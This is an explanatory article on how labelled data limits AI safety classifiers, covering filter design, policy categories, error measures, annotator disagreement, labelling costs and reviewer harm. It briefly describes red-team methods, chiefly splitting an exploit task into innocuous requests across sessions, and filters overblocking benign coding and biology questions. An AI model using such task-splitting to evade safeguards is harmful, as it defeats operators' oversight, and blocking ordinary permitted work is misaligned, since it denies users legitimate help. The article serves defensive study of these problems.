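# The ground-truth bottleneck in building classifiers for AI safety filters

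## Safety classifiers and the labels they depend on

A safety classifier is a program, usually a language model, that scores a user's prompt, an AI system's reply or the whole exchange for a defined kind of harm. When the score passes a threshold, the operator's software acts, for instance by blocking the reply or adding the account to an investigator's list. A classifier that blocks content is called a filter.

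Developers add classifiers because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't fully prevent misuse. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company responds with a stack of defences that combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar stack, in which the classifiers must process trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words).

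Most safety classifiers learn from examples that someone has already labelled harmful or harmless, and developers test all of them on further labelled examples. The labels that developers treat as correct, in training or testing, are the ground truth. How much a shortage of these labels limits a filter depends on the kind of classifier it uses.

### What each kind of classifier has to go on

An input filter checks the prompt before or while the model starts to answer, and an output filter checks the reply. Google says in its developer guidance that input filters often target attempts to get around the content policy, while output classifiers catch generated text that may break it. The two also differ in how much delay they cause. An input check can often run alongside the main request, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis points out, but an output check may have to hold text back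 before the user sees it.

Splitting the work this way leaves a gap, because a filter that checks the reply without the prompt can miss harmful content written in a code that the user set up in the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed this at Anthropic with an exchange classifier for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, while the model is still writing. Red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of separate filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older pair, but the ratio is rough because only two vulnerabilities were found in the exchange classifier.

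A filter that runs during generation must be accurate and fast, and it must use little compute. The final system in the same paper therefore works in two stages. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines both scores into a decision.

Unlike a harm classifier, a jailbreak detector looks for attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever the underlying request. A blunt request for ransomware is harmful but contains no jailbreak, while an elaborate role-play prompt built to defeat safeguards is a jailbreak even if the user only asks for a cake recipe. A dataset labelled for harm therefore cannot serve as a dataset labelled for jailbreaks. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) excludes jailbreak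 detection from its harm classifier, treating it as a separate line of research with its own categories and models. Some developers make the first stage easier by classifying only the topic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first tier checks whether content relates to biology, which is surely easier to label than whether someone is attempting an attack.

A misuse monitor usually runs after the reply has been sent, so it can take longer and look across many conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. This is meant to catch behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Each post that such an operation requests might look harmless on its own, so the label has to apply to the account or the campaign.

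Some harmful content can be detected without a new judgement. Anthropic compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This method relies on someone having already identified the material, so it cannot detect a harmful request that nobody has written before.

### From a conversation to a blocked reply

Suppose a user pastes a web server's source code into a chatbot, points to a bug, and asks for a working exploit. The user says that a client has paid for a security test.

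The operator first needs a written policy. In July 2026 Anthropic published the policy behind the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5. It sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) and developing exploits. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and fixing known bugs is benign. The classifiers should block the first two categories and allow the benign one. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them.

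The request for an exploit is high-risk dual use, so the policy is to block it, even though security professionals do this work every day. According to Anthropic, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the text of a conversation can't establish either. The company chose to block the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

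A reviewer, or a model standing in for one, then applies the policy and labels the exchange 1 if it is harmful. If the user had asked for a patch to the same bug, the label would be 0. Cunningham and colleagues use one label per exchange, which is too coarse for a filter that must score a reply as it appears. Two replies can open with the same harmless paragraph, yet one ends up labelled 1 and the other 0. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. To avoid this, they weighted the error at each position in proportion to exp(*z*) when training their probe, where *z* is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens. Errors then count most where the probe is most confident of harm and hardly at all in the harmless opening, so nobody has to mark the exact word at which a reply turns harmful.

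The labelled exchange then joins a training set, whose make-up matters as much as its size. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available filter, divides its examples into harmful prompts, harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones (known as hard negatives), and everyday harmless prompts on subjects such as programming and health. The request for a patch would be a hard negative. Without such examples, a classifier may learn to treat any mention of a software flaw as dangerous. The everyday prompts correct false alarms on clearly harmless traffic. Training sets can be very large. PolyGuard, a filter for 17 languages that *TRACE* (2026) evaluates, learned from 1.91 million pairs of prompts and responses.

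Training adjusts the classifier so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose the request for an exploit now scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the filter blocks it depends on the threshold, which reflects a choice about which mistakes to accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers still block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

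In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. This requires counting refusals but no harm labels. It fixes how often the filter will interrupt users, but does not show how much harm it will catch.

If the score is over the threshold, the reply stops. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, the developer then receives an ordinary response with "refusal" as its stop reason and, in most cases, a named category such as "cyber". The refusal can arrive before any text or partway through. If it arrives partway through, the developer should discard the incomplete text. The developer can also arrange for another model to take the request. The page warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the "cyber" category,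 so an honest penetration tester may also be refused.

### Four measures

Take 1,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful, and a classifier that flags 28 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 8 in 10, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 20 in 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 8 in 28, or about 29%. Most flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones, and precision falls further as harmful messages become rarer.

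Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch a ninth harmful message but also raise 40 more false alarms, and precision would drop to 9 in 69, or 13%. Artificial Analysis found this trade-off among the filters it compared, some of which caught more unsafe examples but also blocked more benign ones.

Recall also takes more work to estimate than precision. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking only the 28 flagged messages, but to estimate recall they have to find the two that the classifier missed among the 972 unflagged messages.

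The share of traffic that a classifier flags is easy to count, but it mixes two of these measures together:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% in a month-long shadow run on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives that figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are equal only if harmful queries made up a negligible part of the flags. The looser wording matters little here, because the false positive rate of any classifier that beats chance cannot be higher than its flag rate. But finding out how many of the flagged queries were harmful requires labeling them.

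### Labels for training and labels for evaluation

A modest number of random labeling mistakes may do little harm in training, because the classifier learns from the bulk of the examples, but each mistake in the evaluation labels directly affects the score. Evaluation examples also have to stay out of the training set, or the classifier can score well by memorizing them. A method that removes the need for labels in one of these stages can therefore still need them in the other.

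The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, were trained on synthetic data, which a language model wrote to fit a set of written rules, so nobody had to label real conversations about weapons. To test the probes and classifiers, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, none of whom had contributed exchanges to the training data. People then attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. Language models graded the answers, using rubrics that language models had also written. Humans therefore contributed mainly the attacks, which synthetic training data had not replaced.

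*GLiGuard* (2026) follows a similar pattern with public data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied additional training labels for the category of harm and the jailbreak strategy, and the evaluation used eight existing labelled datasets. A prompted classifier, a general language model that applies a written policy, needs no training labels, but its operator still needs labelled cases to measure how often it is wrong.

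A small evaluation set can't show precisely how often a classifier misses harmful messages. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes classifiers trained on one labelled dataset, Aegis 2.0, and tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from another, Toxigen. The researchers set a threshold at which no harmful record was missed. Even if new harmful messages came from the same source, zero misses in 100 examples would only rule out a miss rate above about 3% at 95% confidence, which is a loose guarantee for a service with millions of users.

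Measured error rates also depend on the choice of evaluation examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, and notes that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Those tests cover the model without its surrounding classifiers, but the same caution applies to testing a filter. An operator can use a deliberately hard test set to compare two systems, but not to estimate what share of harmful messages gets through in average traffic.

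### Expensive, uncertain and soon out of date

Labeled examples of harmful content are scarcer than labeled examples for ordinary tasks. Most people never send a harmful request, so even a large sample of traffic contains few. The worst material is also dangerous or illegal to hold, and the people who produce it try to hide it.

The bottleneck consists of three problems, and solving one may not help with the others. The most obvious is that labeled examples are hard to get. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe* merged categories because public training data on child sexual abuse and on weapons was too sparse to support a separate category for either, and it also found little data on self-harm. Examples of attacks that beat a good filter are even harder to get. In the red-teaming of Anthropic's final system, about 198,000 attempts produced only one high-risk vulnerability.

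Labels also carry uncertainty that a bigger budget does not remove. A reviewer cannot determine the correct label for the penetration tester's request from its text alone. Even when the facts are clear, the label depends on whose policy applies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) acknowledges that its categories encode one deployment policy, that its labels inherit the conventions of their source datasets, and that operators with a different policy should relabel the data.

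Labels also become outdated when a developer changes what its classifier should block. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed its safeguards, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic regarded what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work, but accepted more false alarms on ordinary coding to block it. It later loosened Fable 5's classifier for biology so that it would block far fewer benign requests.

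A label can go out of date even when neither the attackers nor the policy have changed. Fable 5's policy blocks searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, so the right label for a request depends on what those models can do. Anthropic illustrates a related scale for rating jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

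## Deciding what counts as harmful

Besides a list of forbidden topics, reviewers need to know whether they are judging the prompt or the reply, and how to label cases that are borderline or fit no category. Developers settle these points in a labelling guide, and each choice changes which examples are labelled harmful.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Nvidia defined harm for a public dataset of 34,248 prompts and exchanges. They started with 12 categories, such as violence and threats, plus an "Other" option. Annotators who chose "Other" picked from a list of further hazards or described the problem in their own words. The researchers later sorted these answers into nine extra categories, including fraud and malware, so the labelling exposed gaps in the policy. Annotators could also mark ambiguous exchanges "Needs Caution". Operators can treat those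 exchanges as harmful or safe, depending on how strict they want the filter to be, so the same annotations can produce two different training sets.

The annotators judged whole exchanges, so a harmful request followed by a refusal was labelled unsafe even though the reply was harmless. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used the human verdict as the label for the prompt and, where it was "unsafe", had three language models judge the reply separately. Classifiers trained on these separate labels became substantially better at judging replies. The researchers also counted a jailbreak attempt as an unsafe prompt even if its subject broke no rule. A developer with a separate jailbreak detector might well reverse this convention.

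Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for Claude Fable 5 has to make finer distinctions, because requests that look alike can belong in different categories. Anthropic prohibits activities that are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. It judges each activity in general, so it prohibits evading antivirus software even though defenders regularly do this themselves. The table shows how the policy applies to some requests that a reviewer could easily confuse.

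| Request | Category | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a piece of malware | Prohibited | The help improves the malware |
| Take malware apart to see how it works | Benign | The help explains the malware |
| Write a phishing message that delivers malware | Prohibited | The message carries malware |
| Write a scam message without malware | Out of scope | Fraud alone is outside this policy |
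| Find a flaw that other models can also find | Low-risk dual use | What other models can do |
| Find a flaw that other models can't easily find | High-risk dual use | What other models can do |
| Fix a flaw that someone has already identified | Benign | The flaw is already known |
| Write an exploit for that flaw | High-risk dual use | The result is attack code |

A reviewer labeling data for this classifier would label the scam message 0, because the policy covers only cybersecurity. If someone later merged these labels into a general harm dataset, the scam message would count as harmless there, even though most people would call it harmful.

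### When the text does not contain the label

The text of a request is often not enough to determine whether the user is authorised, as with the penetration tester's request for an exploit. Suppose 1,000 users send that request, 900 of them professionals and 100 of them attackers. A classifier that reads only the text must give all 1,000 the same score, so it either blocks the 900 professionals or lets the 100 attackers through. Further labelling would only give a more precise estimate of the attackers' 10% share. Asking users to state their authorisation doesn't help much, since an attacker can make the same claim.

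An operator can get the missing fact from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, with classifiers that block less, for security professionals who apply and qualify. The classifiers can then allow a request from one account and block the same request from another. The person vetting the applicant now makes the difficult judgement instead of the person labelling the exchange, and at least has evidence about the applicant's identity.

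To properly label a request to find a software flaw, someone would have to test whether other widely available models can find the same flaw. Anthropic did this for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon researchers' report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These results are good evidence for a low-risk label, but nobody could run such tests for every request in a training set.

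Attackers can also spread a task over several conversations so that no single one deserves a positive label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes about 74 hours of red-teaming by Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, which reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one involved identifying and patching a flaw, which the policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall aim to Fable 5.1. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model.

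The correct label for every individual request in all ten sessions was 0. A reviewer who saw a whole successful session, including the other model's work, would probably label it 1. Both labels can be right, because one applies to a request and the other to a session. A filter that receives one conversation at a time can't learn the session label, however many examples it is trained on.

### The safety margin

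Anthropic's classifiers have a safety margin, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores slightly too low. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets a request just past the boundary usually gets only a harmless answer.

Because of the margin, "false positive" can mean two things. In its June post, Anthropic applied the term to the harmless requests that users would find blocked, including those it had decided to block. In the September system card, Anthropic defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a low-risk request in the margin is arguably not a false positive.

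The two definitions can give very different false positive rates. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 1,000 harmless requests, and the operator meant to block 45 of them. The false positive rate is 6% when measured against harm labels, but 1.6% (15 out of 955) when measured against the operator's intentions. Users get 60 refusals either way. Anyone comparing two filters therefore needs to know which definition each developer used, because a developer who reports only the lower figure leaves out the 45 harmless requests blocked deliberately as a safety margin.

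Some complaints at Fable 5's launch were about refusals that look like mistakes under both definitions. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads an offensive security research team at IBM, as saying the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, said the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding among the benign uses it does not intend to block. These anecdotes give no error rate, but they suggest the launch classifier reacted more to the topic than to the four categories.

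An operator can widen a filter's safety margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling borderline examples as positives. The threshold is easy to move back, but relabelling is harder to undo because a positive label then means "block this" and no longer records whether anyone thought the example harmful. Storing the policy category alongside the decision to block would preserve that information.

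### How far qualified people agree

Trained experts disagree about what counts as harmful even when they have all the relevant text. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists from a group of more than 170 clinicians reviewed over 1,800 replies in conversations about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary traffic, since these conversations were difficult, but borderline cases are where a classifier most needs reliable labels.

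Agreement between professionals and the public can be lower still. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 raters in the United States and dropped 19 for poor work, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the labels. The expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4%, only the raters' verdict was.

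The crowd was more lenient than the experts, even though a rater who answered "yes" to any one of the detailed safety questions counted as calling the conversation unsafe. The experts wrote the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied distinctions that the crowd didn't share or notice.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

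κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The next table applies kappa to the mismatch Aroyo and colleagues found, per 100 conversations. The 30 and the 4 are their figures. The other cells assume that the experts called half the conversations unsafe, roughly the balance the researchers sampled for.

| | Crowd: unsafe | Crowd: safe | Total |
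|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Expert: safe | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The two sides agree on 20 + 46 = 66 conversations, so *p*ₒ is 0.66. If each side had kept its totals but assigned its labels at random, both would have chosen "unsafe" for 0.50 × 0.24 = 12% of conversations and "safe" for 0.50 × 0.76 = 38%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.50, and kappa is (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32. Agreement of 66% is therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

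OpenAI's 71–77% is raw agreement, and the corresponding kappa depends on how often the clinicians approved of a reply. If each approved of half the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when harm is rare. If two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 1,000 messages but have no flagged messages in common, they agree on 980 messages, or 98%, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. A developer who reports 98% agreement on ordinary traffic may therefore have reviewers with no shared idea of what is harmful.

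### Why disagreement limits measured accuracy

Suppose that, for every reply in a test set, 85% of clinicians would give one verdict and 15% the other. Two clinicians picked at random would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, close to the middle of OpenAI's range. If one clinician, picked at random for each reply, supplied the test labels, the best possible classifier would always predict the majority verdict and score 85%. The other 15% of its predictions would count as errors only because the clinician who labeled those replies held the minority view.

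The limit can also be lower. If clinicians were unanimous on 49% of replies and evenly split on the rest, they would again agree 74.5% of the time. But no classifier could do better than chance on the split cases, so the best possible score would be 74.5%. For this level of agreement, the limit lies between 74.5% and the higher figure above, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where. A classifier could exceed the limit by learning the habits of one clinician who had labelled the whole test set, but that would hardly make it a better filter.

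Outright labelling mistakes cause a similar problem, and it is severe for filters with very low false positive rates. Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 test examples harmless, but five are harmful. A perfect filter flags those five, so its measured false positive rate is 0.5%. If the target is 0.1%, the perfect filter fails the test, while a worse filter that misses all five can pass. A test set for such a filter therefore needs a label error rate well below the error rate the developer hopes to measure.

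Disagreement figures don't measure that error rate. To find it, an auditor has to check a sample of labels against the written policy and separate those that contradict the policy from those the policy doesn't settle. Ghosh and colleagues audited 10–15% of each batch and collected at least three annotations per item, but their annotators still agreed only about 74% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from careless mistakes and badly designed questions. Their 34% mismatch therefore can't be read as a 34% error rate.

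### Choosing one label, or keeping several

Majority voting is the usual remedy, and it works well against careless mistakes. In the example where 85% of clinicians share a view of every reply, using the majority vote of three clinicians as the label would raise the best possible score from 85% to about 94%. But where clinicians are evenly split, the result is random whether three vote or 101. Voting also discards the margin, so a 2–1 decision looks the same as a unanimous one in the training set.

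Expert adjudication produces more consistent labels when the experts set the definition. Whether a request falls under Anthropic's high-risk category depends largely on what Anthropic meant, which its policy staff can judge better than a crowd can. The case for expert adjudication is weaker for mental health conversations, where there is no author to consult and clinicians disagree on about a quarter of replies. Appointing one clinician as adjudicator would make the labels consistent but give little reason to think them more correct.

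Aroyo and colleagues instead kept every vote. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, three raters have about a 35% chance of producing a majority for "unsafe", so the label depends heavily on which raters are chosen. With 104 raters, the share of "unsafe" votes should be close to 40%. A developer can train the classifier to predict 0.4 instead of 0 or 1, and decide separately how much objection is enough to block a reply. Because the researchers also recorded each rater's age, gender and race or ethnicity, a developer can check whether the objections come mainly from one group, which a majority vote would hide.

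The drawback is that measuring the spread of votes takes many raters. Aroyo and colleagues note that most labelling projects use three to five per conversation. Each additional vote costs money that could have paid for labelling a new example. The spread is probably most useful in the evaluation set, which is small, and for harms that depend on social judgement. It adds little for ransomware. A filter must still eventually block the reply or let it through, however much the raters disagree.

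When reviewers disagree because of a policy's wording, rewriting the policy can help. Anthropic's July policy on software flaws, for example, required a reviewer to ask whether other models could find the flaw. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead lets anyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers block searches in compiled programs. A reviewer can usually see which of the two the user has supplied. Anthropic chose this distinction because attackers often have only the compiled program, while defenders tend to have the source. The new rule makes labels far easier to agree on, but Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. The rule will block them too, so some labels will be wrong.

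### When the right label changes

That rewrite also reversed some existing labels. A request to find a subtle flaw in a user's own source code, one that no other model could easily find, was a positive under the July policy and became a negative on 1 September. A classifier trained on the old label would keep blocking it, and an evaluator using the old test set would count that block as a success.

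Anthropic had already made a larger change of this kind to its biology classifier. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to block and what to allow, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It developed new training data from these rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model, but that figure doesn't measure how much harmful content the new version misses.

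Developers who generate training data from written rules can regenerate it when the rules change. A dataset like Aegis 2.0, with 86,736 human annotations, is harder to update because someone has to work out which annotations the new policy affects, and labels that record only "safe" or "unsafe" don't help. If reviewers also recorded the category and the reason for each label, the developer could find and relabel every request to search for a software flaw, for example, without rechecking the requests for ransomware.

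Changes in grading rules can have the same effect on test results. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a new test for influence operations that counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model doesn't complete the request. A reply that was acceptable under a more lenient rule could fail this test, so comparing scores from before and after such a change can't show whether a model improved unless someone regrades the old replies.

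The outside world can change a label without anybody editing the policy. Anthropic built this into the scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks that it proposed in July 2026. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
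- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. But if the score for going beyond existing tools is zero, the process ends at CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known the jailbreak is.

Under this rule, the Log4Shell jailbreak gets a serious severity rating in 2021 and a rating of zero today. Both ratings are correct for their date, so nobody can interpret a severity label stored without its date.

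The same applies to any training label that depends on what other models can do. As widely available models improve, requests that were once high-risk become low-risk, and a classifier trained on the old labels will block more and more requests that attackers could complete with other models. Improvements in the developer's own model can call for more caution instead. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity, so some borderline requests became more likely to be blocked even as Anthropic loosened its policy on source code.

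## What human labels cost, and which ones cannot be had

Whenever a new policy or a more capable model makes old labels wrong, the operator needs fresh ones. For harmful examples, most of the expense lies in finding them, because reviewers who pick messages at random spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. The average cost of each harmful example, or positive, is

cost per positive = price per label / prevalence

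Suppose, for illustration, that a label costs $0.50, which pays for two minutes of work at $15 an hour, and that one message in 10,000 is harmful. Reviewers would then read an average of 10,000 messages to find each harmful one, at a cost of $5,000. A training set with 1,000 harmful messages would need 10 million labels, or more than 160 years of full-time work. Requiring three votes on each message would triple the cost.

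Reviewers can instead read only the messages that an existing filter has flagged. If one flagged message in five is harmful, finding a harmful one costs $2.50. But this saving applies only to harm that the filter already recognises. For example, a filter might flag 400 of a million messages and catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The other 20 are among the 999,600 unflagged messages, or about one in 50,000, so finding one by random review would cost about $25,000.

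Some labels need an expert. If the expert is paid $150 an hour and spends ten minutes on each label, a label costs $25, and every figure is 50 times higher. This price is also illustrative.

| Where reviewers look | Harmful share | Cost per positive at $0.50 a label | Cost per positive at $25 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages, at random | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Messages the filter flagged | 1 in 5 | $2.50 | $125 |
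| Messages the filter let through | About 1 in 50,000 | About $25,000 | About $1.25 million |

The 20 missed messages are probably the most useful for training, since the filter already gets the other 80 right. Missed messages also become more expensive to find as the filter improves. If it caught 95 of the 100 harmful messages, only five would be left, and each would cost about $100,000 to find even at the lower price. Active learning, in which the model picks the examples that people label, is one attempt to reduce this random reading.

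An operator can also save expert time by having cheaper reviewers screen the messages first. Suppose they check the 400 flagged messages for $200 and pass 100 of them to an expert, who charges $2,500. If those 100 include 76 of the 80 harmful messages, each confirmed positive costs about $36 instead of $125. But the expert never sees the harmful messages that the cheaper reviewers fail to recognise. If the lenient crowd in the DICES study had screened the conversations first, the experts would not have seen many of the ones they called unsafe.

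### What expert labels have bought

Advice to stop taking a medicine can save one patient and endanger another, so a reviewer without medical training can't label it reliably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, needed expert labels to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice. Pareto, the contractor that recruited the experts, describes the project in *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*.

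Licensed doctors, therapists and career coaches first wrote scales for grading the severity of harm from 0 to 4. Two experts then graded each piece of advice independently, and a third stepped in if their grades differed by more than one level. A one-level difference could still matter if the cutoff between safe and harmful fell between the two grades.

The team had GPT-4o write the advice instead of searching real conversations for it, but the model refused to write the most harmful kinds, even when the prompt explained the research. The team wrote fuller explanations, tracked the refusals, and generated extra examples to make up for them. It ended with 6,707 graded examples about medicine, mental health, careers and relationships. At the illustrative $25 a grade, two grades for each example would cost about $335,000.

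Searching live conversations for harmful advice would have cost far more than generating examples of it. When the institute later ran the finished classifier on live conversations, it flagged 0.09% of replies. If harmful advice is roughly that common, getting two expert grades for every reply would cost about $55,000 per harmful reply found. Experts still had to grade every generated example, but if half of those were harmful, grading would cost $100 per harmful example.

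Training on these grades raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 77% to 96%. GPT-4o scored 93% on the same task without training on the experts' grades, so the 19-point gain overstates the labels' value to anyone who could have prompted a stronger model instead. The trained Llama model still had a lower error rate than GPT-4o, 4% against 7%, and is small enough to check every reply cheaply. Pareto sells expert labelling, so it has an interest in the result.

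In the live study, 2,302 people asked a chatbot for advice, and whenever the classifier flagged a reply, the software replaced it before the person saw it. Pareto concludes that 22 people would otherwise have received harmful advice, and that nobody did. The second conclusion holds only if the classifier missed nothing. The classifier was wrong on 4% of test examples but flagged fewer than one in 1,000 live replies, so it can't have wrongly flagged anything close to 4% of them. Either its test errors were mostly misses, or the live replies were much easier to judge than the test examples. If the errors were mostly misses, some harmful advice may well have reached participants.

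In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used experts more sparingly to build a filter for finance, healthcare and law, where technical language can hide a harmful request. For example, a prompt asking how to obscure "high haircuts" in asset valuations may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms, mostly by automated filtering of Wikipedia entries, and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three language models from different developers then sorted each example into a category of harm or marked it harmless. The researchers kept an example only if at least two models chose exactly the same category, which excluded 4.8% of the specialised examples.

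Domain experts annotated only the 2,275 test examples. At $25 a label, those annotations would cost about $57,000, and expert labels for all 58,928 examples in the dataset would cost almost $1.5 million. On the expert-labelled test set, the filter beat WildGuard, a general-purpose filter, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. Language models' votes can therefore be good enough to train a specialised filter, at least where the models already know the terminology.

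Some of that advantage may come from familiarity, because the training and test examples come from the same dataset, which WildGuard was not trained on. Expertise also doesn't settle every label. One example labeled harmful in the dataset asks how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome at different bookmakers whose odds differ. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal, but many betting platforms forbid it. A finance expert can explain how arbitrage works, but whether a filter should block the question depends on the operator's policy.

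An operator that can afford only a few thousand expert labels would probably do best to have experts write the definitions, as they did for Pareto, and then label the test set, as they did for Choi and colleagues. Mistakes in either do more damage than scattered mistakes in the training labels.

### What the work does to reviewers

The price of a label does not include the work's effect on the labeler. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point to mental health risks, including post-traumatic stress disorder, from seeing large volumes of traumatic material.

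Having reviewers read flagged messages is the cheapest way to find harmful examples, but it also exposes them to the most harm per hour. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random messages will probably see nothing harmful, while one who reads 1,000 flagged messages, a fifth of them harmful, will see 200. This exposure matters little when the messages ask for help with malware, but a great deal when they contain images of child abuse.

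Better detection doesn't necessarily reduce reviewers' exposure to abusive images. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, and about 200 would still be abusive. Reviewers would save almost half their time, nearly all of it on harmless images, but would see about as much abuse as before in fewer hours.

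The usual methods of improving labels make this worse. For example, having three people vote on every image means that three people have to look at it. Rodriguez and colleagues add that every viewing harms the child in the image again. An operator therefore can't make up for the harm of a second opinion by raising wages. Hash matching spares reviewers from seeing known images, but someone still has to look at the new ones.

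### Images that are illegal to possess

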